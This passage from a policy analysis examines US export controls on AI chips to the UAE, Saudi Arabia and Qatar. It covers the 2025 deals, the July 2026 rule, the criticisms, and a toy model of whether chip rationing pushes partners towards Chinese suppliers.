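President Trump visited all three countries in May 2025. In Abu Dhabi, he and his hosts announced an AI partnership that included plans for a 5,000-megawatt AI campus there, which would be the largest outside the United States. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* calls the partnership a "new global benchmark" for securing models, chips and data. According to The Cipher Brief, the White House said the UAE had committed to "stringent measures to prevent diversion". More than a year later, members of Congress were still asking what the two governments had agreed on export controls.

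The number of chips is unclear too. *Kamlager-Dove, Meeks Demand Answers from Lutnick on Trump's Financial Interests* (2026), a press release from the Office of Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, says Trump approved 500,000 chips for the UAE, including 100,000 for G42, but does not give a period. investingLive (2025), summarising a Wall Street Journal report, says the deal promised several hundred thousand Nvidia chips a year, and Just Security says G42 had sought 100,000 a year, so 500,000 is probably an annual figure. "Approved" is also misleading, because the framework was not an export licence and BIS still had to grant one before any chips could ship.

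In return, the UAE promised to invest a dollar in the United States for every dollar of chips it received. The figure Middle East Eye gives for this promise, around $1.4 trillion over ten years, is the UAE's general investment pledge, which Sheikh Tahnoon, G42's chairman, had brought to the White House two months before the chip deal. Matching the chips alone would require much less. At roughly $65,000 a chip, including a share of the server, 500,000 chips a year would cost about $330 billion over ten years. Middle East Eye notes that it has been hard to track how much of the Gulf's pledged money has arrived.

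The Trump administration abandoned the Diffusion Framework in the same week as the visit. Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee later listed this among the policies that benefited the UAE, since it could now receive three or four times as many chips. But the increase depended on BIS approval, because the 2023 licence requirement still applied to the Gulf. Abandoning the Framework had removed both its cap and its presumption of approval for orders under the cap.

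### Waiting for licences

*Delays to Trump's UAE chips deal frustrate Nvidia's Jensen Huang, officials* (Tanna, 2025) reported in early October that the deal was "stuck in neutral" nearly five months after the two sides signed it. Some senior administration officials were as frustrated as Nvidia.

The licences were delayed partly because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department grants them, wanted the Emiratis to finalise their American investments first, according to investingLive. This financial condition was unrelated to diversion, and it came on top of a security demand that G42 had met by removing its Huawei equipment.

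US officials also disagreed about whether to trust the UAE. National Security Council staff had tried to play down Trump's stop in Abu Dhabi because of Emirati ties to China, according to Middle East Eye, and some defence and intelligence officials thought he had overlooked the security problems in his rush for deals. Trump later fired many of those council staff. But resistance to selling directly to G42 continued, and the first licences, in October, excluded the company.

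According to Just Security, Emirati leaders' frustration was growing by the early summer of 2026, but no senior Emirati official appears to have criticised the Trump administration publicly over the delay. They had good reason to keep quiet while Lutnick was still deciding. Gulf governments carried on with their own AI plans. AGSI, a Washington think tank that studies the Gulf, notes that the UAE released the reasoning model K2 Think in September 2025. A few weeks earlier, Humain had launched an Arabic chat app and said it would open data centres with American chips in early 2026.

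### 35,000 chips each

On 19 November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s. The GB300 is a newer chip than the B200, from the same Blackwell generation. Because the limit is set in GB300 equivalents, a company could presumably buy more chips if it chose weaker ones.

G42 had wanted 100,000 chips a year, so the 35,000 approved were about four months' supply. Humain had announced plans for 600,000 over three years, and its approval covered about 6% of them. Just Security estimates that 35,000 chips would fill a 100-megawatt data centre, which is a fiftieth of the planned capacity of the Abu Dhabi campus.

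The approvals look much more generous than the Diffusion Framework. Even if a GB300 is no more powerful than a B200, 35,000 of them have the computing power of about 80,000 H100s. Each company was therefore approved for more in one decision than the Framework's basic cap of about 50,000 H100s would have allowed its whole country over three years. The Emiratis still had reason to be disappointed, because Trump had raised their expectations in May.

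*US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman, 2026) treats the sales as a core part of "Compute Diplomacy", which means using computing power to strengthen alliances. If that was the aim, the slow deliveries did not help. Humain received at least some Blackwell chips in December 2025, according to Just Security. *UAE doubles down on US tech and AI ambitions amid Iran war* (Essaid, 2026) reports that the UAE's first shipment of advanced Nvidia chips did not arrive until early May 2026, almost exactly a year after Trump's visit. This was presumably the first shipment under the new deal, since Microsoft already had a licence for chips in the country.

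After US and UAE officials met in March, the State Department reiterated its commitment to "continued UAE access" to American AI chips, "with demonstrable security compliance", Bloomberg Government reported. Four months later, BIS stopped requiring licences for G42 altogether.

### What the Iran war changed

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in early 2026, and Iran retaliated against the Gulf states. In early March, drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon moved customers' work to other regions and expected a "prolonged" recovery, according to *Saudi's Humain turns to outside investment* (Hancock, 2026). Iran's Revolutionary Guards also threatened Stargate UAE, the part of the Abu Dhabi campus that G42 is building with OpenAI and Oracle.

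The attacks weakened the economic case for putting chips in the Gulf. Just Security estimates that before the war it took about 22 months to connect a 100-megawatt data centre in the UAE, slightly less than in the United States. Its wartime estimate adds six months to construction, 10% to non-computing building costs, and a yearly insurance premium of 0.5% of capital spent. With those changes, a data centre in the UAE would probably earn less than one in the United States.

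CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI* asks whether siding with Washington protected the Gulf states or made them targets. Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE had committed roughly $2.5 trillion to technology investments linked to the United States. DW's *How the Iran war has disrupted Abu Dhabi's AI strategy* (2026) describes pressure on the UAE's plans but notes the country's reputation for resilience.

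But the war strengthened the UAE's political case for chips. The UAE supported the American campaign, Operation Epic Fury, and Tahnoon and other officials approached the White House directly after the fighting began, according to The Jerusalem Post's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) likewise connects the July decision to the UAE's growing role in American strategy towards Iran. Years of lobbying had already produced the May 2025 framework and 35,000 chips for G42, but the war probably explains why the next step was so large.

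### The July 2026 rule

BIS published the new terms as a final rule, without first asking for public comment, and the rule took effect on 10 July. It moved the UAE out of two groups of concern, D:3 for chemical and biological weapons and D:4 for missile technology, and into A:5, which also includes Poland and India. Emirati officials had long complained about the D:4 listing.

Under the requirements that BIS was then enforcing, the move to A:5 alone would have let almost every buyer in the UAE import AI chips without a licence. To prevent this, BIS wrote that it would keep enforcing the licence requirement for the UAE, then exempted a short list of recipients. A start-up in Dubai therefore still needs a licence to import Nvidia's best chips, unlike one in Warsaw.

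The table below shows how the rule treats each kind of recipient, as set out in the Federal Register. The last column refers to Strategic Trade Authorization, the licence exception for certain military, space and industrial goods.

| Recipient in the UAE | Needs a licence for AI chips? | Can use Strategic Trade Authorization? |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No | Yes |
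| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No | Yes |
| G42 and Core42 | No, until 6 April 2027 | No |
| MGX | Yes, but BIS intends to review applications favourably | No |
| Everyone else, including state-owned companies and government contractors | Yes | No |

The exemption applies only if the final recipient and every end user are on the list. Eastland and King point out in *US eases export curbs on UAE, opening door for AI chip sales* that it has no limit on quantity.

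MGX is an Abu Dhabi technology investor backed by G42 and also chaired by Tahnoon. The law firm Steptoe stresses that MGX is not an approved entity, so it still has to apply for each licence. But BIS has told MGX in advance to expect a favourable review. This could help MGX if it invests in Emirati data centres that neither G42 nor an American company owns.

Other companies can ask BIS to add them to the list. The commerce secretary must decide within 30 days, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The Defense and Energy departments, which normally help review export licences, have no stated role in this decision. A small group close to the president could therefore give another Emirati company unlimited access within weeks.

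#### Must G42 become American?

G42 and Core42 will automatically lose their exemption on 6 April 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect, unless BIS says otherwise. If they have not become "U.S. companies" by then, they must apply to keep it.

BIS did not define "US company" in the rule. Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* takes it to mean a company headquartered in the United States. Emirati officials have reportedly said that G42 will also become majority American-owned. The difference matters because Tahnoon could move G42's headquarters without giving up control. Selling a majority stake would address Washington's original worry about him much more directly, but the UAE's national AI company would no longer be Emirati.

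Hancock reported in September that G42's executives had held preliminary talks with US companies about selling a majority stake. No sale appears to have followed by early December. The deadline gives Washington some influence over G42, but it applies only to future purchases. G42 can keep chips it imports before April, so it has a reason to order early if it is worried about losing its exemption.

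### Critics and replies

#### Oversight

Just Security's main objection is that the United States gave up control over how G42 uses American chips, since the security conditions in G42's earlier licences no longer apply. The rule also has no terms on remote access. Chris McGuire, a former official in the Trump and Biden administrations, responded to the decision by calling the UAE a potential "backdoor for China".

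McGuire also warned that sales to the UAE would worsen the shortage of chips for American data centres. BIS says in its summary of the rule that the new access will not compromise building digital infrastructure in the United States, but it did not include a test for this. By contrast, a company selling H200s to China must certify that American customers will have enough chips.

Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, objected to the UAE's inclusion in A:5. In an August 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), she wrote that every other country in the group belongs to at least one of the international bodies that coordinate export controls. The UAE belongs to none and, according to Warren, has not tried to join. She also cited a Politico report that Commerce Department officials had overruled their staff's warnings about diversion to China.

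The Commerce Department bases its case for easing controls on the US alliance with the UAE. *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) cites the UAE's status as a major defence partner, its help in the Iran war and its commitment to preventing diversion. The rule itself adds that the UAE is a "regional leader" in trade controls. These are reasonable grounds for selling the UAE drones, but much weaker evidence that G42 can keep Chinese hackers and customers out of a data centre. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, likewise said that being a good partner against Iran did not prove an ability to secure a data centre.

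Core42's reply was more specific. 商傳媒's *美國升級阿聯酋出口地位 Core42稱強化AI供應鏈安全* (2026) reports that its chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, said Core42 had built its controls with help from Microsoft and the US government and would not weaken them under the new status. The controls may well stay as strong, since G42 wants to attract American customers and needs to keep Washington's trust before April. But a company can change a voluntary policy more easily than a licence condition. *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* (Combs, 2026) reports that the chip-tracking system G42 proposed in February is also voluntary. Because G42 no longer needs a licence, whether it builds that system is now a better test of its intentions.

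#### What did Washington get?

Just Security found no new Emirati security commitment in exchange for the upgrade, and no visible concession on relations with China or Russia. The Commerce Department's announcement is largely consistent with this, since it says the UAE "reaffirmed" a promise of matching investment that it had already made in May 2025.

BIS also wrote in the rule that Emirati direct investment in the United States was worth over $1 trillion. BIS seems to have counted a pledge as money already invested, since Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026) reports that the UAE has pledged to invest that sum.

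If G42 does come under American ownership, that would be a substantial concession, because US authorities would have more power over the company. But the UAE received the benefit first. It also got wider access to defence and space technology that does not depend on G42's ownership.

#### The Trump family's business ties

Early in 2025, companies linked to Tahnoon reportedly paid about half a billion dollars for a 49% stake in World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency firm. The press revealed the stake in January 2026. Warren's office later said Trump had personally made $263 million in connection with the deal (Senate Banking Committee, *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips*, 2026). Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove said the arrangement "smells like it could be an illegal pay-to-play scheme".

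The White House denies any conflict of interest. In a statement carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), it said that Trump's assets were in a trust that his children managed. This is a weak answer, since his children also run the crypto firm. At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, testified that he had not discussed the UAE's export restrictions with World Liberty or the Trump family. He did not answer the question of whether Lutnick had.

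No public evidence shows that officials issued the rule in return for the investment. They kept chips from G42 for most of 2025 even though Tahnoon's companies had already invested, and the war is another plausible explanation for the July decision. Still, the Commerce Department should explain the decision more fully than it has, because it helped a business partner of the president's family and reportedly went against staff advice. Uncertainty about the motive is also a problem for the UAE, because a later administration that saw the upgrade as corrupt would find it easier to reverse.

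### Saudi Arabia's wait

Saudi Arabia remains in group D:4. The Commerce Department has not announced an approval for Humain beyond the 35,000 chips of November 2025.

Humain plans 1,900 megawatts of AI data centres by 2030 and more than 6,000 by 2034. At Just Security's ratio of 35,000 chips to 100 megawatts, the 2030 target would need about 665,000 chips of the same power, close to the 600,000 Humain had talked about buying. The chips it has been approved to buy would fill about 5% of the 2030 capacity.

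Humain continued to sign deals in 2026. In late August it agreed to build a 250-megawatt data centre with Together AI, an American cloud company. It has also worked with Amazon, which plans a 50-megawatt AI zone in Saudi Arabia. The Washington Institute lists these among several Saudi technology deals from around that time. The Together AI site alone could hold about 88,000 GB300s, two and a half times the number Humain has been approved to receive. Humain cannot fill the site unless the US government approves more chips or an American partner supplies them.

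A lack of money might hold Humain back before licences do. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund wants the companies it owns to rely less on state funding. Humain is now looking for outside investors and hopes to list its shares in Riyadh and New York by 2029. Consultants at Alvarez & Marsal estimate that Saudi Arabia needs up to $42 billion by 2030 to complete about half of its announced data-centre capacity. Just Security also reports some signs of weaker demand in the region for the best chips. In May, Humain executives gave few details of their plans on a popular Saudi podcast, and some listeners mocked them.

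Saudi Arabia is nonetheless building data centres quickly. Its total capacity, including centres not used for AI, rose from 68 megawatts in 2021 to 467 in the first quarter of 2026, according to official figures that Hancock cites.

No Saudi official appears to have publicly demanded the same status as the UAE, although Just Security expects the kingdom to ask for it. Soliman told Fortune that Humain is seeking foreign investors partly to prepare for "a G42-style arrangement with Washington". If so, Saudi Arabia has responded to the UAE's new status by trying to qualify for a similar one. Humain's work with the Chinese AI company MiniMax could make qualifying harder.

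### Qatar's 300,000 chips

Qatar received a much larger promise than Humain. On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department announced that it would authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips for the country through 2028. QAI, the national AI company, can have up to 100,000 of them, and the other 200,000 are for data centres that American companies operate in Qatar. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) values the chips at tens of billions of dollars. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the department's new term for AI.

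Morningstar describes the American data centres as owned, rather than operated, by US companies. But in Abu Dhabi, Microsoft runs its cloud in buildings that G42 owns. A similar arrangement in Doha would give Qatar a bigger role than the split suggests.

The published conditions cover physical access, remote access and "Know Your Customer" checks, which require operators to verify who is using the chips. BIS will monitor compliance, but the announcement includes no schedule for site inspections and no consequences if Qatar breaks the rules. It describes the requirements as similar to those in earlier deals in the region, so they are probably close to those G42 accepted in 2025 and no longer has to meet.

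The Commerce Department also mentions the economic partnership worth at least $1.2 trillion that Qatar promised during Trump's 2025 visit, but it does not link any particular investment to the chips. Qatar has not published how many chips it originally wanted, so it is impossible to say whether 300,000 fell short.

QAI's share is about one chip for every 30 people in Qatar, compared with about one for every thousand people in Saudi Arabia under Humain's approval. The figures are not fully comparable, because American companies can apply to bring more chips into Saudi Arabia and the Commerce Department did not specify the type of chip in the Qatari deal. The gap still shows how far the new system has moved from the equal country caps of the Diffusion Framework.

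### Did the grievance move to the next country?

The table compares the deals. For the UAE, the quantity sought in 2025 is G42's own request, which was smaller than the national framework's total.

| Country | Date | Chips sought | Chips approved | Conditions | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE (framework) | May 2025 | Probably 500,000 a year | None immediately | Matching investment and measures against diversion | US companies, the government and G42 now have access under the July 2026 rule |
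| UAE (G42) | November 2025 | 100,000 a year | Up to 35,000 | Security and reporting, details unpublished | First chips arrived in May 2026; G42 no longer needs the licence |
| UAE (approved recipients) | July 2026 | No public figure | No limit | G42 and Core42 must become US companies or reapply by 6 April 2027 | In force |
| Saudi Arabia (Humain) | November 2025 | 600,000 over three years | Up to 35,000 | Security and reporting, details unpublished | Some chips delivered; more would need a new licence |
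| Qatar | November 2026 | No public figure | Up to 300,000 through 2028 | Physical and remote access, customer checks | Deal signed; no deliveries announced |

Saudi Arabia now has the strongest grounds for complaint. In 2024, an Emirati official thought it unfair that the US grouped his country with its neighbours. The UAE has since left that group, but Saudi Arabia is still in it and has a smaller approval than Qatar. Israel, which did not need licences for ordinary purchases, could object only to the UAE's wider privileges.

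So far, though, Israel and Saudi Arabia have shown little public sign of the same grievance. Israeli ministers were quiet about the July rule, and the Saudis seem to have been too. Saudi leaders may be complaining privately, as the Emiratis did in 2025. They may also see the UAE's success as evidence that patience, investment and help in a war can win better terms. Qatar's deal came only four months after the Emirati upgrade, which would encourage the Saudis to keep negotiating.

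That gives each government a reason to treat its neighbour's latest deal as the minimum for its own. It also makes the terms hard to justify on security grounds alone. The UAE has fewer conditions than Qatar, but no American official has publicly explained why Emirati data centres are safer. Saudi Arabia can infer several possible requirements for A:5 status from the UAE's example, but no clear standard.

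The Emiratis could become dissatisfied again. Most Emirati companies still need licences, including state-owned ones such as the telecoms company e&. If G42 does not find an American buyer by April, it will have to ask BIS for permission to keep the access it spent years trying to obtain.

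## How could rationing push a partner towards China?

A country that cannot get enough American AI chips can bargain with Washington for better terms, hedge by also buying from China, build its own capacity, or switch to Chinese suppliers altogether. Poland, Israel and the Gulf states mostly bargained, although critics of rationing mostly warn that countries will switch.

### Telling the responses apart

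A country that bargains accepts its dependence on American chips and tries to get better terms. Poland's embassy meetings, Israel's work on tighter export controls and G42's removal of Huawei equipment are all examples of this.

Hedging is harder to recognise, because talks with Huawei can also be a way to bargain with Washington. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* suggests that other countries might copy the Gulf states by approaching both the United States and China. The United States could respond with a better offer or with more pressure to pick a side.

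Building can mean designing chips, as India hopes to do, or only opening more data centres. A national data centre full of Nvidia GPUs reduces a country's dependence on American cloud companies but not on BIS. CSIS describes a more independent "Third Way", in which a group of Tier 2 countries would develop their own modest technology stack of chips, data centres, software and AI models. They could design specialised chips for industrial work, perhaps using RISC-V, an open standard for processor design that no company controls, though CSIS admits that most AI chips of this kind are at an early stage. European satellite makers took a similar route when they designed products without American parts.

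A country can switch to Chinese technology in one layer of the AI stack and not in another. If it runs a Chinese open-weight model on Nvidia chips, it has adopted Chinese software but is still Nvidia's customer.

| Response | Good evidence | Easily mistaken for it |
|---|---|---|
| Bargain | A request to Washington with an offer attached, such as new export controls | Complaints to the press |
| Hedge | New orders from both American and Chinese suppliers | Talks with Huawei, or Chinese equipment that predates the limits |
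| Build | New money for chips outside US control | An older plan with a new justification |
| Switch | Chinese chips installed in place of an American order | A Chinese purchase the country would have made anyway |

Even good evidence that a partner has turned to China does not show that rationing was the cause. G42 used Huawei equipment before the US required licences for chip exports to the UAE, and Huawei can win orders on price alone. The clearest evidence would be a country that applied for American chips, failed to get them and then bought Chinese ones for the same project.

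### Why complaints are a poor guide

In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that dissatisfied customers can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change things, which he called voice. For most customers exit is easier, because buying another brand takes less time and effort than complaining. Loyalty makes people more likely to stay and complain.

With AI chips, protesting is easier than switching suppliers. A minister can protest to the US ambassador in an afternoon, but a country that wants to replace Nvidia has to find another supplier and adapt its software. A partner with no alternative supplier would therefore probably protest loudly. It would also have a reason to exaggerate its interest in China, since Washington is more likely to listen to a customer who might leave.

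The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman (2019) explain why leaving can be hard. They argue that global economic networks tend to grow around a few hubs, and that a state with authority over a hub can use it to coerce others. They call this "weaponized interdependence". *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner 2020) defines the term as a condition in which an actor can exploit its place in a network to gain a bargaining advantage.

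Farrell and Newman distinguish two ways a state can use a hub. It can gather information from what passes through the hub (what they call the panopticon effect), or it can keep others from using it (the chokepoint effect). One of their main examples is SWIFT, the messaging service banks use for international payments. The United States and its European allies have used SWIFT to trace money and to cut off Iranian banks.

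Farrell and Newman's account fits AI chips fairly well. A few American companies design nearly all the advanced ones, and the foreign direct product rule gives Washington authority over chips made in Taiwan. BIS uses the chokepoint when it refuses a licence, and gets some of the benefits of the panopticon when it makes G42 report on its data centres. But Farrell and Newman say the strategy works badly in markets with many sellers, such as oil. If China became a large exporter of AI chips, the chip market would become a little more like oil's.

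They also expect countries to resist. Countries stay in a network only while the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, and some will try to leave or reshape it. After the US cut the Chinese telecoms company ZTE off from American suppliers in 2018, the Chinese government seems to have seriously reconsidered its reliance on foreign chips.

Farrell and Newman, following Drezner, think American network power is most likely to decline quickly if US allies defect, because allies control important hubs or could credibly build alternatives. For AI chips, the most important allies are the Netherlands and Japan, which make equipment that Chinese chip factories need. Poland and India have nothing comparable to withhold. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) warn in *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* that the Dutch and Japanese might stop cooperating on equipment controls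 if the US restricted chip sales to every ally. The Framework insulted many of America's friends, but it put the Netherlands and Japan, the two best able to help China make chips, in Tier 1.

### A simple choice model

A small model, for illustration only, can show when a partner might switch. The numbers are invented.

A partner wants N chips, and the US will let it buy K. There is a probability p that Washington will cut the partner off, and complying with American conditions costs the equivalent of c chips. A Chinese chip does a fraction r of the work of an American one, and Chinese companies have Q of them on offer. If the partner can have only one supplier, it compares these two values:

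American offer: K(1 − p) − c

Chinese offer: r × min(N, Q)

The partner buys min(N, Q) chips, the smaller of the two numbers, because it cannot buy more than are available and does not want more than N. Both N and Q are in American-chip equivalents.

Suppose the partner wants 100,000 chips and may buy 50,000, roughly the Framework's three-year cap. The risk of a cut-off is 10%, compliance costs the equivalent of 5,000 chips, and a Chinese chip does 40% of the work of an American one. The American offer is then worth:

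50,000 × 0.9 − 5,000 = 40,000

If Chinese companies can supply only 5,000 chips, their offer is worth far less:

0.4 × 5,000 = 2,000

Even 5,000 AI chips is more than double the roughly 2,000 that Huawei offered Egypt, according to the Washington Examiner's *America’s sanctions are now China’s Huawei sales pitch* (2026).

If Chinese companies can supply 100,000 chips, the two offers tie:

0.4 × 100,000 = 40,000

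The partner has the same grievance in both cases. It has a realistic alternative only in the second.

The size of the American ration also affects whether China can match the US offer. If the US allowed only 30,000 chips, its offer would be worth 22,000, and China could match it with 55,000 of its own chips. If the US allowed 60,000, its offer would be worth 49,000. China couldn't match that, because the partner wants only 100,000 chips, and 100,000 Chinese chips do the work of 40,000 American ones.

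The risk of a cut-off matters less while Chinese chips are scarce. With 20,000 Chinese chips on offer and the original American ration, the partner would prefer the Chinese chips only if that risk exceeded 74%.

An r of 40% is favorable to China, at least for early 2025. CSIS cites figures that put Huawei's best AI chip at about 12–18% of the speed of Nvidia's best. At 18%, 100,000 Chinese chips would do the work of only 18,000 American ones.

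#### What the model leaves out

Chips already in a partner's data centre would usually keep working after a cut-off, although the formula treats them all as lost. But AI chips need replacing after only three to five years, according to *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries Are Any Good* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025). A ban on new sales would therefore hurt more each year.

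A supplier can withdraw models and cloud services much faster. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export-control law to make Anthropic withdraw two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide because of a cybersecurity risk. Nolan (2026), in *Microsoft's Brad Smith on Washington's AI policy*, reports that Fable 5 was available again early the next month. Microsoft's Brad Smith said foreign governments had misread the order, which was meant to stop everyone, including Americans, from using the models. Even if that is true, it would not reassure a foreign hospital that had lost access overnight. Smith also said customers would not buy American services without confidence in "continuity of supply".

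The Framework may have had a similar effect on trust even though its caps never applied. CNAS (2025), a Washington security think tank, says the caps signalled that the United States was willing and able to control access to computing power. Even after the Trump administration dropped them, Poland and India could not rule out a later president restoring them.

The example also leaves out delay. A partner that needs computing power for four years but waits one of them for its chips loses a quarter of the benefit. In the example, 50,000 American chips would be worth as much as 37,500 delivered on time, and the value of the whole American offer would fall from 40,000 to 28,750. About 72,000 Chinese chips would match it, if they could arrive on time. The Emiratis waited about a year for their first chips under the 2025 deal, and this delay may have mattered more to them than the formal limit.

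The model also leaves out resentment. CSIS points out that telling a country it is unlikely to lead in AI is very different from telling it that it may not try. A government might accept somewhat less computing power to escape such a restriction, although the countries in this dispute have shown little sign of doing so.

### Why exclusivity matters

A partner has to choose between suppliers only if one of them insists. Otherwise it can buy its full American allocation and use Chinese chips for the rest of its needs:

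K(1 − p) − c + r × min(N − K, Q)

The table uses the same numbers as before.

| What the partner buys | Value if 5,000 Chinese chips are on offer | Value if 100,000 are on offer |
|---|---|---|
| American chips only | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Chinese chips only | 2,000 | 40,000 |
| Both | 42,000 | 60,000 |

Hedging is the best choice in both columns, which is one reason to expect more hedging than switching. The table slightly understates the value of hedging when Chinese supply is plentiful, because a partner that lost its American chips could order more Chinese ones.

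Suppose the US sells only to partners that buy nothing from China. If 5,000 Chinese chips are on offer, a partner that accepts this exclusivity condition gives up the equivalent of 2,000 chips, so accepting is easy. G42 was in roughly this position in 2023. If 100,000 are on offer, the partner gives up the equivalent of 20,000, a third of the computing power it could otherwise have had.

At that point Washington can also lose the customer by requiring exclusivity. Suppose Chinese chips improve slightly and do 45% of the work of American ones. A partner free to mix would buy 50,000 of each and get 62,500. Under the exclusivity condition it would get 40,000 from the United States or 45,000 from China, so it would give up American chips entirely. The same condition that keeps a partner from buying Chinese chips while they are scarce can therefore lead it to buy them once they are plentiful.

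Some proposed conditions are much broader than others. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy want companies that receive large numbers of American chips to cut financial ties with China and remove Chinese technology. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* suggests that Gulf governments should also replace Chinese cloud services with American ones, though it concedes that a complete break with Chinese AI is unrealistic. At the time, the Emirati government platform TAMM relied on the Chinese company Tencent, and Huawei was helping the Saudi government build a data platform.

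Removing Huawei equipment from a building full of Nvidia chips has a clear security purpose and affects one company. Moving a whole government off Tencent's cloud would cost more and do less to protect those chips. Emirati officials made a similar distinction when they agreed to separate from China in sensitive technology but not in the rest of the economy. Daniel Castro (2025) of ITIF, a technology policy think tank, warned that pressing countries to choose between the US and China could alienate partners and strengthen China.

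### The argument that rationing helps China

Microsoft's Brad Smith made the best-known version of this argument in *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep* in February 2025. He wrote that customers in Tier 2 countries had begun to worry about getting enough American computing power. He argued that they would look elsewhere and that the caps would become a "gift" to China's AI sector. He compared the danger to China's rapid rise in 5G telecoms equipment a decade earlier.

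Microsoft had a lot of money at stake. It planned to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure that year, less than half of it outside the United States, and had just announced a $700 million expansion in Poland. Smith wanted to remove the caps but keep the Framework's security standards. That position is reasonable, and it also suits Microsoft, which already has the staff and systems to meet those standards, while smaller competitors would find them harder to meet.

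Nvidia and Oracle, an American cloud and software company, lobbied against the whole rule. *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (Winter-Levy, 2025) reports that industry opponents argued the rule would hand most of the global AI market to Chinese companies such as Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. Oracle called it "the most destructive to ever hit the U.S. technology industry". Winter-Levy considers some of this opposition self-serving, which seems fair, since Nvidia sells the chips and CSIS thought Oracle's planned $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia would probably break the Framework's 7% limit.

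These companies' commercial interest does not make their argument wrong, and people outside the companies made it too. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) predicted that the rule would reduce demand for American chips and encourage countries to build computing ecosystems without them. This warning is more about countries building alternatives than about their switching to Chinese chips, and it could prove right even if China had no chips to spare.

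Trump administration officials defended their Gulf deals by saying that China would sell AI chips to the Middle East if the United States did not, Just Security reports. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said the administration's policy "boxes China out of the Middle East", according to Fast Company (2025). In July 2025 Trump ordered a programme to promote exports of the American AI stack, which the think tank IFP describes as an attempt to strengthen the US position as the world's AI supplier.

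The administration has not applied this reasoning consistently. In November 2026 it imposed licence requirements on Malaysia, Indonesia and three other countries where Chinese technology companies were already active. Officials evidently thought diversion was a greater risk there than losing customers, at least for buyers without an American parent company.

### The argument that scarcity gives Washington leverage

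Supporters of conditions reply that a partner cannot switch to Chinese chips if none are for sale. Winter-Levy wrote in January 2025 that China's ability to "backfill" American orders had been a major concern inside the Biden administration, but that officials found no evidence China could soon export AI chips in large numbers. Huawei did not appear to have equipped a single data centre outside China with its advanced AI chips, and China was still importing and smuggling in foreign chips for its own use. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, made much the same argument about Chinese supply.

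If Chinese factories cannot make enough chips for China, every chip sent to the UAE or Saudi Arabia would leave one fewer at home, as ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, pointed out in a reply to Sacks. Beijing might accept that loss for a small, prestigious project, but it would be much less likely to do so for a 5,000-megawatt campus.

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy concluded in May 2025 that the US had more leverage over the Gulf than it would probably have again for years. They wanted Washington to use it to get promises of better security and limits on Gulf investment in Chinese AI and semiconductors. They argued that threatening to stop future exports was the strongest way to enforce those promises.

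That threat also makes the partner more afraid of a cut-off, which is p in the model. Partners will accept a high p while they have no alternative, but it gives them a reason to look for one. Just Security adds that leverage could shift once the chips and money start moving. If the Gulf states decided that Washington had broken its side of a deal, they could freeze their investments, return to Chinese suppliers or even try to seize the chips.

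Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy wanted to loosen the caps by moving Israel, Poland and the entire EU into the favoured group, giving India a higher limit and dropping the 7% rule for trusted cloud companies. Their advice on Poland was close to Microsoft's. They also warned that if the US overestimated the value of its chips to other countries, it could alienate partners and lose market share to China.

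### The premise in dispute

The two sides disagree mainly about how many useful AI chips China can export, and how soon. The model represents this with Q and, to a lesser extent, r. If Q is small, most partners will bargain even when Washington attaches demanding conditions, but if Q is large, the same conditions give them a reason to turn to China.

Estimates of China's total AI chip production vary widely. Just Security cites reports that China would make about 400,000 Huawei AI chips in 2025, fewer than the 500,000 Nvidia chips a year that the US had reportedly promised the UAE alone. CSIS cites a projection of 1.8 million by the end of 2025. Neither estimate covers how many would be left for foreign buyers.

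Smith's comparison with 5G depends on the same premise. Huawei won 5G contracts because it could deliver large amounts of good, cheap equipment. Similarly, China had armed drones to sell when the US refused to sell them to Arab partners. In early 2025, Huawei had no comparable supply of AI chips.

The companies' better argument is that a small sale now could lead to larger ones later, because moving to another kind of chip is expensive once developers have written software for the first. Just Security suggests Beijing may hope to win later sales this way with modest clusters of Huawei chips running DeepSeek's models. But the same lock-in favours Nvidia, which already has most of the customers. And as long as factory capacity limits Chinese production, extra foreign orders will not lead to many extra chips.

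CSIS took a middle position. It expected the Framework to hold only while compliance cost less than switching, alternative chips remained too inefficient, and China's AI industry developed more slowly than Washington expected. These conditions roughly match c, r and Q, and the US government directly controls only the first.

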